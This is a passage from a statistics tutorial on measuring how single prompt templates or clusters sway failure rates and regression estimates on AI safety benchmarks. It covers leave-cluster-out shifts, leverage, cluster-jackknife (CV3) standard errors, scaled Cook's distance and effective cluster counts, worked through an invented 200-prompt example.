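Suppose a second model fails on 9 of the 80 prompts in A, 4 of the 40 in B, 1 of the 10 in C and none of the others. Its failure rate is 7%, so it appears to be 2 percentage points safer than the first model. Without template C, the first model fails 5.26% of the time and the second 6.84%. Removing C therefore reverses the order of the two models and shifts the difference between their failure rates by 3.58 points.

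That figure is also the first model's shift, 3.74, minus the second model's, 0.16. Ten models form 45 pairs, so with ten templates there are 450 pairwise shifts. An analyst can get all of them by subtraction after calculating only 100 single-model shifts, one for each model and template.

A broken template that both models fail on can badly distort their published rates but barely change the difference between them, because the shifts mostly cancel in the subtraction. If the second model had failed on eight of the ten prompts in C, its rate would have been 10.5%, and deleting C would have changed the difference between the models by less than 0.1 points. Miller gives the corresponding result for variances, in which pairing subtracts twice the covariance of the two models' scores and so helps most when the same questions are hard for both models. Both benefits depend on the models having answered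 the same prompts, since the shifts no longer cancel reliably if each model answered its own random selection.

### Regression coefficients

An evaluator may want to know which kinds of attack work. Suppose templates C and D wrap their requests in a role-play and the other eight ask directly. Linearly regressing the outcome on a constant and a role-play indicator estimates the difference in failure rate between the two groups. The model fails on 8 of the 20 role-play prompts (40%) and 10 of the 180 direct ones (5.6%), so the role-play coefficient is 34.4 percentage points. The standard error is 6.3 points when prompts are treated as independent, which makes this look like very strong evidence that role-play weakens the model's safeguards.

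MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, give a quick way to recompute the coefficients without any one cluster. Let $X_g$ and $y_g$ be the rows of the predictor matrix and the outcomes that belong to cluster g. The least-squares estimate depends on the data only through $X^TX$ and $X^Ty$, and each of these is a sum over clusters. Deleting a cluster is therefore a subtraction:

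$$\hat\beta_{(g)}=\left(X^TX-X_g^TX_g\right)^{-1}\left(X^Ty-X_g^Ty_g\right).$$

In the role-play regression, $X_g^TX_g$ is a two-by-two array holding the number of prompts in the template and the number that use role-play. The vector $X_g^Ty_g$ holds the number of failures and the number of role-play failures. For the whole benchmark these counts are 200 and 20, and 18 and 8. For template C they are 10 and 10, and 8 and 8. Subtracting gives

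$$\hat\beta_{(C)}=\begin{pmatrix}190&10\\10&10\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}10\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.056\\-0.056\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second entry, the role-play coefficient, is −5.6 points without template C, so role-play seems to make the model slightly safer. Without template D, it is +74.4 points. The apparent evidence about role-play comes from just these two templates, which give estimates with opposite signs.

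With p coefficients, the analysis takes G inversions of a p-by-p matrix, which takes little computation for any ordinary benchmark. Once the cluster totals have been calculated, the individual prompts are no longer needed. An evaluator who keeps the prompts private could therefore publish the totals, and outsiders could calculate every leave-cluster-out estimate from them. For a plain failure rate, the totals are the number of prompts and the number of failures in each template.

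The subtraction formula gives the new coefficients but doesn't explain why they moved. A second expression, which Hansen (2025), in *Jackknife Standard Errors for Clustered Regression*, uses to study the variance, is better for that. The full estimate satisfies $X^TX\hat\beta=X^Ty$. The leave-cluster-out estimate satisfies the same equation with cluster g's contributions removed:

$$\left(X^TX-X_g^TX_g\right)\hat\beta_{(g)}=X^Ty-X_g^Ty_g.$$

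Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{(g)}=(X^TX)^{-1}X_g^T\left(y_g-X_g\hat\beta_{(g)}\right).$$

The last bracket contains the prediction errors for cluster g, which are its outcomes minus the predictions of a regression fitted to the other clusters. The terms in front determine how much those errors can change each coefficient. When the only predictor is a constant, the expression reduces to the earlier formula for a failure rate, and the prediction errors sum to $N_g(\bar y_g-\bar y_{(g)})$.

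Prediction errors are generally larger than ordinary residuals because the full regression was fitted partly to the cluster's own data. For example, the full role-play regression predicts a 40% failure rate for template C, so the average residual there is 40 points. The regression without C predicts 0%, so the average prediction error is 80 points.

All these formulas are exact for linear regression. Logistic regression requires a fresh fit for each deletion, or a one-step approximation to it.

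### Leverage and partial leverage

MacKinnon and colleagues define the leverage of a cluster as

$$L_g=\operatorname{tr}\left(X_g^TX_g(X^TX)^{-1}\right),$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This equals the sum of the ordinary leverages of the observations in the cluster. The cluster leverages add up to p, so their average is p/G. How far above the average counts as high is a matter of judgement, but MacKinnon and colleagues suggest that twice the average probably doesn't qualify and five times probably does.

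For a failure rate, leverage is $N_g/N$, the cluster's share of the prompts. Template A has a leverage of 0.40, four times the average, while C has 0.05. But A has less than a fifth of C's influence, because its failure rate is close to that of the rest of the benchmark.

A cluster with high leverage can make standard errors less trustworthy even when its influence is small. In *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, MacKinnon (2026) compares two samples that each have nineteen clusters of 500 observations. Inference may be quite reliable if the twentieth cluster has 10 observations, but every method is likely to do badly if it has 10,000. One possible remedy is to give all clusters equal weight, but MacKinnon advises against doing this mechanically because observations in tiny clusters then count for far too much. In the equally weighted version of the invented benchmark, for example,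 each prompt in C counts eight times as much as a prompt in A.

When a regression has several predictors, total leverage can mislead an analyst who cares about only one of them. Partial leverage is the version for a single coefficient. The analyst regresses predictor j on all the other predictors and keeps the residuals, written $\tilde x_j$, which hold the variation in that predictor that the others can't account for. Cluster g's partial leverage is its share of that variation:

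$$L_{gj}=\frac{\tilde x_{gj}^T\tilde x_{gj}}{\tilde x_j^T\tilde x_j}.$$

Here $\tilde x_{gj}$ is the part of $\tilde x_j$ that belongs to cluster g. The partial leverages add up to 1 across clusters. In the role-play regression, templates A and C have similar total leverage (0.44 and 0.50), but their partial leverages for the role-play coefficient are 0.04 and 0.45. Template A matters a good deal to the constant but hardly at all to the role-play effect. Templates C and D together provide 90% of the information about that effect.

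MacKinnon and colleagues also convert these shares into an effective number of clusters. The simplest version assumes that errors within a cluster are uncorrelated, and equals one divided by the sum of the squared partial leverages. By this measure, the ten templates are equivalent to 4.5 clusters for the failure rate and only 2.5 for the role-play coefficient. If outcomes within a template were perfectly correlated, the effective number for the failure rate would fall to 1.8, because template A would dominate the variance.

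Some predictors vary within templates. For example, an evaluator might translate some of the prompts and fit a regression with a separate constant for each template, so that prompts are compared only with others from the same template. A template's leverage on the translation effect is then proportional to its size times the variance of the translation indicator within it. For templates of a given size, leverage is greatest when half of the prompts are translated. A template entirely in English has no leverage, so deleting it leaves the coefficient unchanged even if the model fails on every prompt.

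Subtracting template averages from the data before making the deletions is safe, because each average involves only one template. But if harm categories span several templates, subtracting their averages beforehand would make the leave-cluster-out estimates wrong, because those averages would still include prompts from the deleted template.

### The cluster-jackknife variance

The leave-cluster-out estimates also provide a standard error. If deleting one cluster at a time moves the estimate a lot, a fresh set of clusters would probably have moved it a lot too. The cluster-jackknife variance, known as CV3, is

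$$CV_3=\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\hat\beta_{(g)}-\hat\beta\right)\left(\hat\beta_{(g)}-\hat\beta\right)^T.$$

For a single number such as a failure rate, the product in the sum is the squared shift. On the invented benchmark, the squared shifts are 0.44 for template A, 1.00 for B, 13.96 for C and 0.22 for each of the other seven. They add up to 16.98. Multiplying by 9/10 gives a variance of 15.28, 82% of which comes from C, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.91 points.

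A variant, CV3J, measures the spread of the leave-cluster-out estimates around their own average instead of around the full estimate. Here that average is 8.99%, almost the same as the full rate, and the standard error is again 3.91. MacKinnon and colleagues find no good reason to prefer either version in general.

The more familiar clustered standard errors use the residuals from the full regression. CV1, the version that software usually computes by default, also multiplies the variance by a small-sample correction, which for a mean is G/(G − 1). The table gives standard errors for both estimates on the invented benchmark.

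| Method | Standard error of the 9% failure rate (points) | Standard error of the 34.4-point role-play effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts treated as independent | 2.02 | 6.3 |
| Clustered formula without correction | 3.85 | 28.4 |
| CV1 | 4.06 | 30.0 |
| CV3 | 3.91 | 53.8 |
| CV3 without the factor (G − 1)/G | 4.12 | 56.7 |

For the failure rate, clustering raises the standard error from 2.02 to nearly 4 percentage points, and the choice of clustered method makes little difference. With the independent standard error, the 95% interval runs from 5% to 13%. With CV3 and the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, it runs from 0.2% to 17.8%. CV3 is slightly smaller than CV1 here, which is unusual, because most of the variance comes from C, a small template with little leverage. For a mean with equal-sized clusters, CV1 and CV3 are identical.

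The choice of method matters much more for the role-play effect because, as Hansen explains, least squares overfits the clusters that dominate a coefficient, which shrinks their residuals and makes CV1 too small. CV3 avoids this by using prediction errors. Hansen proves that the expected value of CV1 can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the true variance, even with many clusters. The expected value of CV3 is at least (G − 1)/G of the true variance, or 90% with ten clusters, as long as every coefficient of interest can still be estimated after each deletion. Removing the factor (G − 1)/G, as in the last row, gives a variance estimate that is never too small on average, but it tends to be too large, especially when leverage is high.

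CV1 and CV3 can disagree even with many clusters of similar size. MacKinnon and colleagues reanalyse an experiment in the Dominican Republic in which new shops opened in 51 of 72 local markets. The data cover between 20 and 55 shops per market, and the estimated effect on log prices is −0.0147, with a p-value of 0.046 using CV1 and 0.11 using CV3. Partial leverage ranges from 0.0001 to 0.064 across markets, and the twelve markets with the highest values are all among the 21 without new shops. Deleting a single market can change the estimate to −0.0107 or −0.0176. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) reports another application, with 70 clusters, in which the CV3 standard error is 47% larger than the CV1 standard error. In a 2026 guide, MacKinnon concludes from simulations that using CV1 never seems preferable.

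A coefficient cannot be estimated after deleting the only cluster that identifies it. If C were the only role-play template, the role-play coefficient would be 74.7 points. Some software would then leave C out of the CV3 sum, giving a standard error under 3.5 points. The effect would look extremely precise because the calculation skipped the only cluster that matters. Hansen instead uses a generalised inverse, which here sets the missing coefficient to zero and keeps C in the sum. The standard error is then 75 points, which is much more sensible for evidence from one template.

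CV3 can be computed without a regression. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) applies it to an econometric estimator that combines many separate treatment effects, recomputing the final estimate with each cluster left out in turn. An evaluator could do the same for a safety index that is a weighted average over harm categories, without deriving a variance formula.

### Cluster Cook's distance

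A cluster Cook's distance compares the shift from deleting a cluster with the uncertainty of the estimate:

$$D_g=\frac{1}{p}\left(\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{(g)}\right)^T\hat V^{-1}\left(\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{(g)}\right),$$

where $\hat V$ is an estimate of the variance of $\hat\beta$. For a failure rate, this is still the shift divided by the standard error, squared. The original measure uses $s^2(X^TX)^{-1}$ for $\hat V$. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, also gave a version for chosen combinations of coefficients. An analyst who cares only about the role-play effect can therefore calculate its distance separately, using the shift in that coefficient and its own standard error.

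Calculating the measure by deleting whole clusters is an established practice in studies that follow the same subjects over time. *Perturbation and scaled Cook's distance* (2012) simulated such data and found that deleting a cluster of ten observations had a larger effect than deleting a cluster of one. For a safety benchmark, the analyst has to decide whether to estimate $\hat V$ assuming independent prompts or allowing for clustering.

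| Template | Shift (points) | Distance, independent variance | Distance, CV3 variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.67 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| B | −1.00 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| C | +3.74 | 3.41 | 0.91 |
| D to J (each) | −0.47 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Template C has the largest distance on either scale, about fourteen times that of B, the next largest. The two columns must rank the templates identically when there is a single estimate, because each column divides all its squared shifts by a single number. With several coefficients the rankings can differ, because the two variance matrices may weight shifts in the coefficients differently relative to one another.

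The size of the distance depends heavily on the variance used to scale it. The independent variance ignores the correlation between prompts, so every distance in its column is 3.7 times as large as the matching CV3 distance. The CV3 variance allows for the correlation, but C's own shift makes up most of that variance, which is why 0.91 is close to the highest value possible on that scale. Distances of 3.41 and 0.91 describe the same deletion, so a published distance means little unless its author names the variance. The divisor also makes a small difference. The figure of 3.41 uses the squared standard error of 2.02 points, whereas Cook's $s^2$, which divides by 199 instead of 200, would give 3.39.

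A third option is to use the variance from a random-effects model like that of Mandujano Reyes. But a single pooled between-cluster variance is poorly suited to a benchmark on which the AI model fails 80% of the time in one template and never in seven others.

Ordinary Cook's distance fails to identify template C, just as it failed to identify the concentrated scenario in the 25-scenario example. Every failing prompt has a distance of about 0.051, whichever template it comes from, because deleting any one of them lowers the failure rate by the same 0.46 points. Every safe response has a distance of about 0.0005. A common rule flags observations whose distance exceeds 4/N, which is 0.02 for this benchmark. The rule flags all 18 failures and nothing else, so it adds no information beyond which prompts failed. Counting the flagged prompts in each template doesn't help much either, because A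 and C have eight each.

The signed shifts should stay beside the distances because squaring removes the direction of a shift. For the role-play coefficient, templates C and D both have a distance of 0.55 on the CV3 scale, but deleting C lowers the coefficient by 40 points and deleting D raises it by 40. Cook recommended printing the residual and leverage components next to the distance for a related reason, which is that an outlying outcome and an unusual set of predictor values can produce equal distances. For a cluster, the corresponding columns would be its leverage, the difference between its failure rate and that of the other clusters, and the signed shift.

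### Software

A spreadsheet with one row per template is enough for a failure rate or a paired difference. For regressions, MacKinnon and colleagues wrote a Stata command, `summclust`, that calculates the size, leverage, partial leverage and leave-cluster-out coefficient for every cluster, along with CV1 and CV3 standard errors. Its `table` option prints the values for each cluster. Dividing the shift in the coefficient by the chosen standard error and squaring the result gives the cluster's Cook's distance for that coefficient. If a coefficient can't be estimated after a cluster is deleted, the command prints a warning and gives the standard error both with and without that cluster. It requires at least one predictor besides the one of interest, so it can't analyse a failure rate on its own.

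An R package of the same name, *Module to Compute Influence and Leverage Statistics for Regression Models*, accepts regressions fitted with `lm` or `fixest`. Stata's built-in option `vce(jackknife, mse)` gives CV3, and `vce(jackknife)` gives CV3J. Since Stata 19.5, `vce(hc3 clustvar)` has given Hansen's version, where `clustvar` is the variable that identifies the clusters.

The Python library *evalci* (2026), made for AI evaluation, resamples whole clusters to produce an interval for the failure rate. To identify template C, an analyst would still need to delete each template in turn. For a failure rate, this takes two totals per template and one division per deletion.

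## Judging whether an influence is large

Deleting template B, which has 40 prompts, from the invented 200-prompt benchmark raises the model's failure rate by 1 point. Deleting any one of the seven templates with no failures, which have ten prompts each, raises it by about half a point. B's shift is about twice as large, but that may only reflect B's size, because deleting more prompts usually moves a failure rate further, whatever the model did on them. To judge a shift, an analyst needs to know how far the rate would move if an unremarkable cluster of the same size were deleted.

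### The size effect

Hongtu Zhu, Joseph Ibrahim and Hyunsoon Cho proved in *Perturbation and scaled Cook's distance* that larger deletions tend to produce larger Cook's distances even when the fitted model is exactly right. Their theorem covers linear regression with independent, normally distributed errors. If one set of observations contains another, deleting the larger set is at least as likely to produce a Cook's distance above any given value. The same ordering holds for any two sets of different sizes if all the predictor values come from one distribution. For correlated data, Zhu and colleagues assume this ordering without proving it.

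For a failure rate we can work out the shift to expect. Suppose that every template has the same expected failure rate, that each outcome has variance σ², and that two outcomes from one template have correlation ρ. The shift is the template's share of the prompts multiplied by the gap between its failure rate and the rate on the rest of the benchmark. On average the gap is zero. Templates are independent, so the variance of the gap is the sum of the variances of the two rates, and the design effect gives both of them:

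$$E\left[(\bar y-\bar y_{(g)})^2\right]=\left(\frac{N_g}{N}\right)^2\sigma^2\left[\frac{1+(N_g-1)\rho}{N_g}+\frac{\sum_{h\ne g}N_h\{1+(N_h-1)\rho\}}{(N-N_g)^2}\right].$$

When ρ = 0, this simplifies to $\sigma^2N_g/[N(N-N_g)]$, and the expected squared shift for the 80-prompt template is 12.7 times that for a ten-prompt template. At ρ = 0.1 the ratio rises to 39.6, because correlated outcomes no longer average out within the larger template. The table uses σ² = 0.09 × 0.91 and gives squared shifts in squared percentage points.

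| Template | Prompts | Observed squared shift | Expected, ρ = 0 | Expected, ρ = 0.1 | Observed ÷ expected, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.44 | 2.73 | 17.7 | 0.03 |
| B | 40 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 5.12 | 0.20 |
| C | 10 | 13.96 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 31 |
| D to J (each) | 10 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Template B's squared shift is 4.5 times that of a template with no failures, but it is smaller relative to what we would expect for its size. It is only 0.20 times the expected value for a 40-prompt template, while the ratio for the smaller templates with no failures is 0.50. Neither result is remarkable, since deleting either kind of template moves the rate less than expected. Template A's shift is surprisingly small, because deleting it moves the rate by only 0.67 points, when a typical shift for a template of its size would be about 4.2. Deleting Template C moves the rate far more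 than expected on any of these comparisons.

The size effect reverses when the headline figure weights clusters equally, as Gray Swan's does, so discounting large clusters would be the wrong correction. Every cluster has the same share of the result, but a small cluster's failure rate is noisier than a large one's. The expected squared shift for a ten-prompt template is then 4.8 times that for the 80-prompt template at ρ = 0, and 1.6 times at ρ = 0.1.

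### Why dividing by size falls short

One remedy is to divide each distance by a measure of how much the analyst deleted. Zhu and colleagues define one called the degree of perturbation, which reflects how much information the deleted observations carry about the parameters. It depends on the model and the predictors but not on the outcomes. For the coefficients of a linear regression with independent errors, it is half the leverage of the deleted set.

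They reject the remedy because the expected distance is not proportional to the degree of perturbation. In the simple case of a failure rate with independent outcomes, a template with leverage L has an expected distance of L/(1 − L) on the independent-variance scale and a degree of perturbation of L/2. Dividing the distance by the degree of perturbation gives 2/(1 − L), which still rises with template size. Template A, with L = 0.4, would still have an expected value 1.6 times that of a ten-prompt template.

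With several coefficients, dividing a distance by its expected value can also mislead, because the spread of the distances may not be proportional to the expected value. In one of the paper's simulations, the distance had an expected value of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.18 for a cluster with a single observation, compared with 0.18 and 0.19 for a cluster of three. A distance three times the expected value is therefore 1.3 standard deviations above the mean for the single observation and 1.9 for the cluster of three, although dividing by the expected value gives 3 for both.

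### Scaled Cook's distance

The solution Zhu and colleagues propose is to compare each cluster with its own expected behaviour. The scaled Cook's distance is

$$SCD_g=\frac{D_g-E[D_g]}{SD[D_g]},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those that cluster g would have if the fitted model were true. A second version uses the median and a matching measure of spread. When cluster sizes and predictors are fixed features of a benchmark, the analyst should hold them constant in both calculations.

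The mean and standard deviation rarely have simple formulas, so the paper estimates them with a parametric bootstrap, a simulation from the fitted model. Adapted to a safety benchmark, the steps are:

1. Fit a model that includes the correlation within clusters. For a failure rate this could be a beta-binomial model with one mean rate and one ρ.
2. Use the fitted model to generate a new pass or fail for every prompt, keeping the templates and their sizes as they are.
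3. Delete each cluster from the simulated results in turn and calculate its Cook's distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Zhu and colleagues found 100 repetitions accurate enough for means and standard deviations, and used 1,000 on real data.
5. For each cluster, subtract the mean of its simulated distances from the observed distance and divide by their standard deviation.

For a plain failure rate, the squared shifts can replace the distances, because any fixed divisor cancels in step 5. If the shifts were normally distributed, the simulation would be unnecessary, because the standard deviation of a squared shift would be √2 times its expected value. The ratios in the table would then convert to scaled distances of about 21 for template C, −0.4 for each template with no failures and −0.6 for B. A negative value means that the cluster has less influence than expected.

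The same simulations show how unusual a scaled distance is. An analyst can calculate the share of simulated values that are no larger than a cluster's observed value, using either that cluster's own simulated values or those of all clusters pooled together. With only 100 repetitions, neither method can reliably distinguish a one-in-a-hundred event from a one-in-a-million event. Both methods also test clusters one at a time, so about five of 100 ordinary clusters would exceed their own 95th percentile. To account for this, the analyst can record the largest scaled distance in each simulated benchmark and compare the largest observed distance with those values.

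Zhu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 12 clusters of one to five observations. When all the clusters followed the model, the average raw distance ranged from 0.11 to 1.21. They then included two clusters with extreme values. One had a single observation, and its raw distance averaged 0.37, lower than the averages for three of the ordinary clusters. But its expected distance was 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so its average was about two standard deviations above expectation. The ordinary cluster with the highest raw distance, 0.70, was slightly below its expected value of 0.82.

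In another experiment, they varied the size of a single cluster that deviated only mildly. On average, its raw distance exceeded those of fewer than 40% of the other clusters when it had one observation, and more than 75% when it had ten. In both cases, the scaled distance was near the middle of its simulated distribution, as it should be for a mild deviation.

Scaling does not always lower a large cluster's rank. The paper also analyses the weights of 298 children, each measured between 2 and 30 times. One child with 22 measurements had a raw distance of 1.16, and another with eight had 0.74. Their order was the same after scaling. A third child had a raw distance of 0.25 but a scaled distance above 21.

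The results on the children also depended heavily on the assumed correlation. One model assumed constant variance and a constant correlation between a child's measurements, and a more flexible model fitted better. Only one child, number 109, had one of the five largest scaled distances under both models. The simpler model also flagged a large percentage of the children, while the flexible one flagged a small percentage. If a simulation flags a large share of a benchmark's templates, the most likely explanation is that the fitted model is wrong.

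### The choice of ρ

A safety evaluator has the same difficulty with ρ. A standard analysis of variance on all ten templates of the invented benchmark gives an estimate of about 0.37. Without template C, the estimate is slightly below zero. C alone creates the apparent correlation, so clusters like C will look fairly normal under a model fitted to data that include it.

The verdict on C depends heavily on ρ. In a beta-binomial model with a mean failure rate of 9% and ρ = 0.1, about 0.5% of benchmarks like this one would have at least one ten-prompt template with eight or more failures, which makes C highly unusual. With ρ = 0.37, the share rises to about 15%, and C is only mildly unusual.

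Leaving C out when estimating ρ has the opposite bias, since removing the most extreme cluster from any benchmark makes the rest look too uniform. An estimate of ρ from other models on the same templates, or from a similar benchmark, would be better than either. Without one, the analyst can repeat the simulation for several values of ρ and report the range of results.

Failures in a safety benchmark are usually rare, so the distribution of shifts has a long tail, and a simulation with pass-or-fail outcomes is much safer than a normal approximation. If the shifts were normally distributed, the probability of a squared shift 31 times its expected value would be less than one in ten million. But the beta-binomial model with the same ρ of 0.1 gives any one ten-prompt template about a one-in-1,600 chance of eight or more failures.

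### A simulated comparison from a published evaluation

AI evaluators have used this kind of simulation at least once. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) estimated the difficulty of prompts in four categories, including refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal of harmless ones. They had nine reference models answer each prompt about 40 times, then fitted a Rasch model, in which the log-odds of a pass equal a reference model's ability minus the prompt's difficulty. Ability and difficulty are both in units of log-odds, or logits.

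Deleting each of the nine models in turn and refitting showed how far the difficulties depended on any one model. The median change in difficulty was between 0.080 and 0.123 logits, depending on the category. For a prompt that a model passes half the time, a change of 0.12 logits shifts the probability of passing by about 3 percentage points.

They also used the fitted Rasch model to simulate 100 sets of results for each category and repeated all nine deletions on every set. In the simulated data, the median change averaged 0.029 to 0.035 logits. The real changes were therefore 2.5 to 3.6 times what random variation would produce under the fitted model, and in each category they exceeded the 95th percentile of the simulated values.

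The comparison is good evidence that the Rasch model does not fully describe the responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that the prompts may draw on more than one underlying ability, but their test can't identify the cause. The scale can still be useful, because the order of the prompts by difficulty barely changed after any deletion, with a rank correlation of at least 0.978, and no deleted model's estimated ability moved by more than 0.082 logits. However, the estimated difficulties of some prompts moved a great deal, by more than 10 logits in the worst cases.

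The simulation gives a reference value for the nine deletions pooled, not for each model. The median change ranged from 0.029 logits after deleting Gemma-3-4B in the sycophancy category to 0.223 after deleting Qwen3-30B-A3B in the over-refusal category. The larger change is about seven times the simulated average for over-refusal. A scaled distance would give each model its own expected value for comparison.

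### Cut-off values

Many analysts skip simulation and use a fixed cut-off. Textbooks often treat a Cook's distance above 1 as large, and Zhu and colleagues mention the critical values of the χ² distribution as another convention. For a single estimate, a distance of 1 means that deleting the cluster moves the estimate by one standard error. The usual χ² critical value, 3.84, corresponds to a move of 1.96 standard errors.

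Neither cut-off works on the cluster-jackknife scale. For one estimate, CV3 is (G − 1)/G times the sum of the squared shifts. Dividing each squared shift by CV3 and adding up the results therefore gives

$$\sum_{g=1}^{G}D_g=\frac{G}{G-1},$$

whatever the data. With ten clusters the distances always add up to 1.11, and with 100 they add up to 1.01. For any cluster to exceed 1, it must account for more than (G − 1)/G of the total, which is 90% with ten clusters and 99% with 100. Template C, which accounts for 82%, has a distance of 0.91.

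When all clusters are the same size, the distance for a failure rate can never exceed a cut-off of 1. The shifts add up to zero, so one large shift requires opposite shifts elsewhere, and the most extreme arrangement gives a distance of exactly 1. The hypothetical benchmark of 25 scenarios with all five failures in one scenario has this arrangement. Deleting that scenario moves the failure rate by one CV3 standard error, so an analyst looking for distances above 1 would flag nothing.

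A distance can slightly exceed 1 when there are unequal clusters or several predictors. Influence may also be divided between clusters. In the role-play regression, templates C and D together account for 99% of the sum, but each has a distance of only 0.55.

Scaling by the independent variance removes the ceiling but can push even average distances above the cut-off. On that scale, the average distance is the design effect divided by G − 1. In the BELLS-O test with a design effect of about 53, the distances of the ten harmful requests would average about 5.9, so a cut-off of 1 would flag an average request. The χ² cut-off of 3.84 is no more dependable, because it would not flag template C, whose distance on this scale is 3.41.

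A relative cut-off is more useful on the CV3 scale. Replacing N with G in the familiar 4/N rule gives 4/G, which is close to four times the average distance. On the invented benchmark the threshold is 0.4, which flags C for the failure rate and C and D for the role-play effect. But a relative rule will usually flag something. With 25 ordinary clusters of equal size and roughly normal shifts, it would flag about one on average.

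The sum of the distances also has a practical use. Dividing the total squared shift by G and taking the square root gives the root-mean-square shift, which is always

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{(g)}\right)^2}=\frac{SE_{CV3}}{\sqrt{G-1}}.$$

A reader can therefore calculate the typical effect of deleting a cluster from just the published CV3 standard error and the number of clusters. On the invented benchmark, it is 3.91/3, or 1.3 points. Only Template C's shift is larger, at 2.9 times the typical effect.

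A cluster can have a small Cook's distance and still be important, as in the Dominican shop experiment that MacKinnon and colleagues reanalysed. The CV3 standard error was 0.0091 with 72 markets, so deleting one market typically moved the estimate by about 0.0011. Deleting the most influential market moved it by 0.0040, or 3.7 times as much. That market's Cook's distance on the CV3 scale is only 0.19, but this is more than 13 times the average, and the market accounts for 19% of the estimated variance.

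None of these scales shows whether a shift matters in practice. If a developer has promised to keep the failure rate under 10%, deleting B, which brings the rate to exactly 10%, may matter more than a much more surprising deletion that lowers it. Before looking at the results, an analyst can choose the smallest shift that would affect a decision, then apply that threshold to the signed shifts in percentage points. The scaled distance is better for finding clusters that the model describes poorly.

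### The effective number of clusters

Uneven clusters make the standard error itself unreliable, and with it every distance that uses it as a divisor. The effective number of clusters measures this unevenness. Its general definition, which MacKinnon and colleagues take from work by Carter, Schnepel and Steigerwald, is

$$G^*(\rho)=\frac{G}{1+\Gamma(\rho)},\qquad \Gamma(\rho)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\frac{\gamma_g(\rho)-\bar\gamma(\rho)}{\bar\gamma(\rho)}\right)^2.$$

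Here $\gamma_g(\rho)$ is proportional to cluster g's expected contribution to the variance of the estimate, and $\bar\gamma(\rho)$ is its average over clusters. If all contributions are equal, Γ is zero and G* equals G. For a failure rate, the contribution is proportional to $N_g[1+(N_g-1)\rho]$. For a regression coefficient, it also depends on the predictors.

On the invented benchmark, the effective number of clusters falls from 4.5 at ρ = 0 to 2.0 at ρ = 0.1, then only to 1.8 at ρ = 1. MacKinnon and colleagues found a similar pattern in a wage regression with 12 industries, where the effective number was 5.5 at ρ = 0, 1.43 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.38 at ρ = 1. Carter and colleagues suggest using ρ = 1 as a kind of worst case when ρ is unknown. If the regression has a separate constant for each cluster, which absorbs the shared correlation, ρ = 0 makes more sense.

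The effective number depends on sizes and predictors but not on outcomes, so it can't reflect template C's failures. An analyst could include outcomes by replacing the expected contributions with the observed squared shifts, which gives 1.5 for the invented benchmark. This adapted version is low because of template C's failures, whereas the standard version is low because of template A's size.

The leverage guides of twice and five times the average, or 2k/G and 5k/G with k coefficients, also concern potential influence. For the failure rate on the invented benchmark, the guides are 0.2 and 0.5. B is exactly at the lower guide, and A is between the two. The upper guide is useless with five or fewer clusters, because it is then at least k, and no cluster's leverage can exceed k.

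The guides can also miss a real problem when there are many clusters. In the Dominican experiment, the highest leverage was 2.8 times the average and the highest partial leverage was 4.6 times. No market reached the upper guide, even though CV1 and CV3 gave clearly different p-values. The effective number of clusters was a clearer warning, at about 34, less than half of the 72 markets.

MacKinnon and colleagues tested how well such measures predict false positives. They generated 3,000 sets of predictor values and drew 10,000 sets of outcomes for each, with no true effect, using either 20 or 30 clusters. Cluster sizes were very uneven; with 20 clusters, the smallest had 8 to 32 observations and the largest had 229 to 378. Each predictor was also zero throughout some clusters, much as an attack type appears in some templates and not others.

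The scaled variance of the partial leverages (their variance divided by their squared mean) predicted unreliable tests better than any other single measure. Apart from a factor of (G − 1)/G, it equals Γ at ρ = 0. When it was near its minimum, tests at the 5% level using CV1 gave false positives 5.8% of the time with 20 clusters and 5.5% with 30. As it increased, the false positive rate rose steeply and almost linearly. Tests using CV3 were slightly too cautious at the minimum, with rates of 3.3% for 20 clusters and 3.9% for 30, and their predicted rates never exceeded 10.5% and 11.8%. These figures depend on how the predictors were generated, so the ordering of the methods is more likely to hold for a safety benchmark than the exact rates.

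### Few clusters

Clustered standard errors can work well even with few clusters. In simulations with 25 clusters and a true accuracy of 70%, *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) found that 95% intervals using clustered standard errors contained the true value about 93% of the time. Intervals that ignored the clusters contained it only 39% of the time at ρ = 0.5 and 22% at ρ = 0.8. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) simulated 10,000 observations and found that clustered intervals contained the true value 95% of the time when there were at least 100 clusters.

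Intervals formed by resampling clusters cover the true score less often when there are fewer clusters. Qiu resampled whole templates to form intervals for GSM-Symbolic, the templated maths benchmark. With 100 problems from 50 templates, the intervals covered the true score 97% of the time, but with ten templates they covered it only 85% of the time. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where the clusters were software repositories, coverage fell from 91% with eight repositories in each stratum to zero with one, because resampling a single cluster can't measure variation between clusters.

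A standard error that is too small makes every Cook's distance too large. The ranking of clusters for a single estimate stays the same, but any fixed cut-off becomes less trustworthy. The wild cluster bootstrap is one way to check the standard error. The analyst refits the regression with the effect of interest set to zero, flips the signs of all the residuals in randomly chosen clusters, recomputes the test statistic, and repeats this thousands of times.

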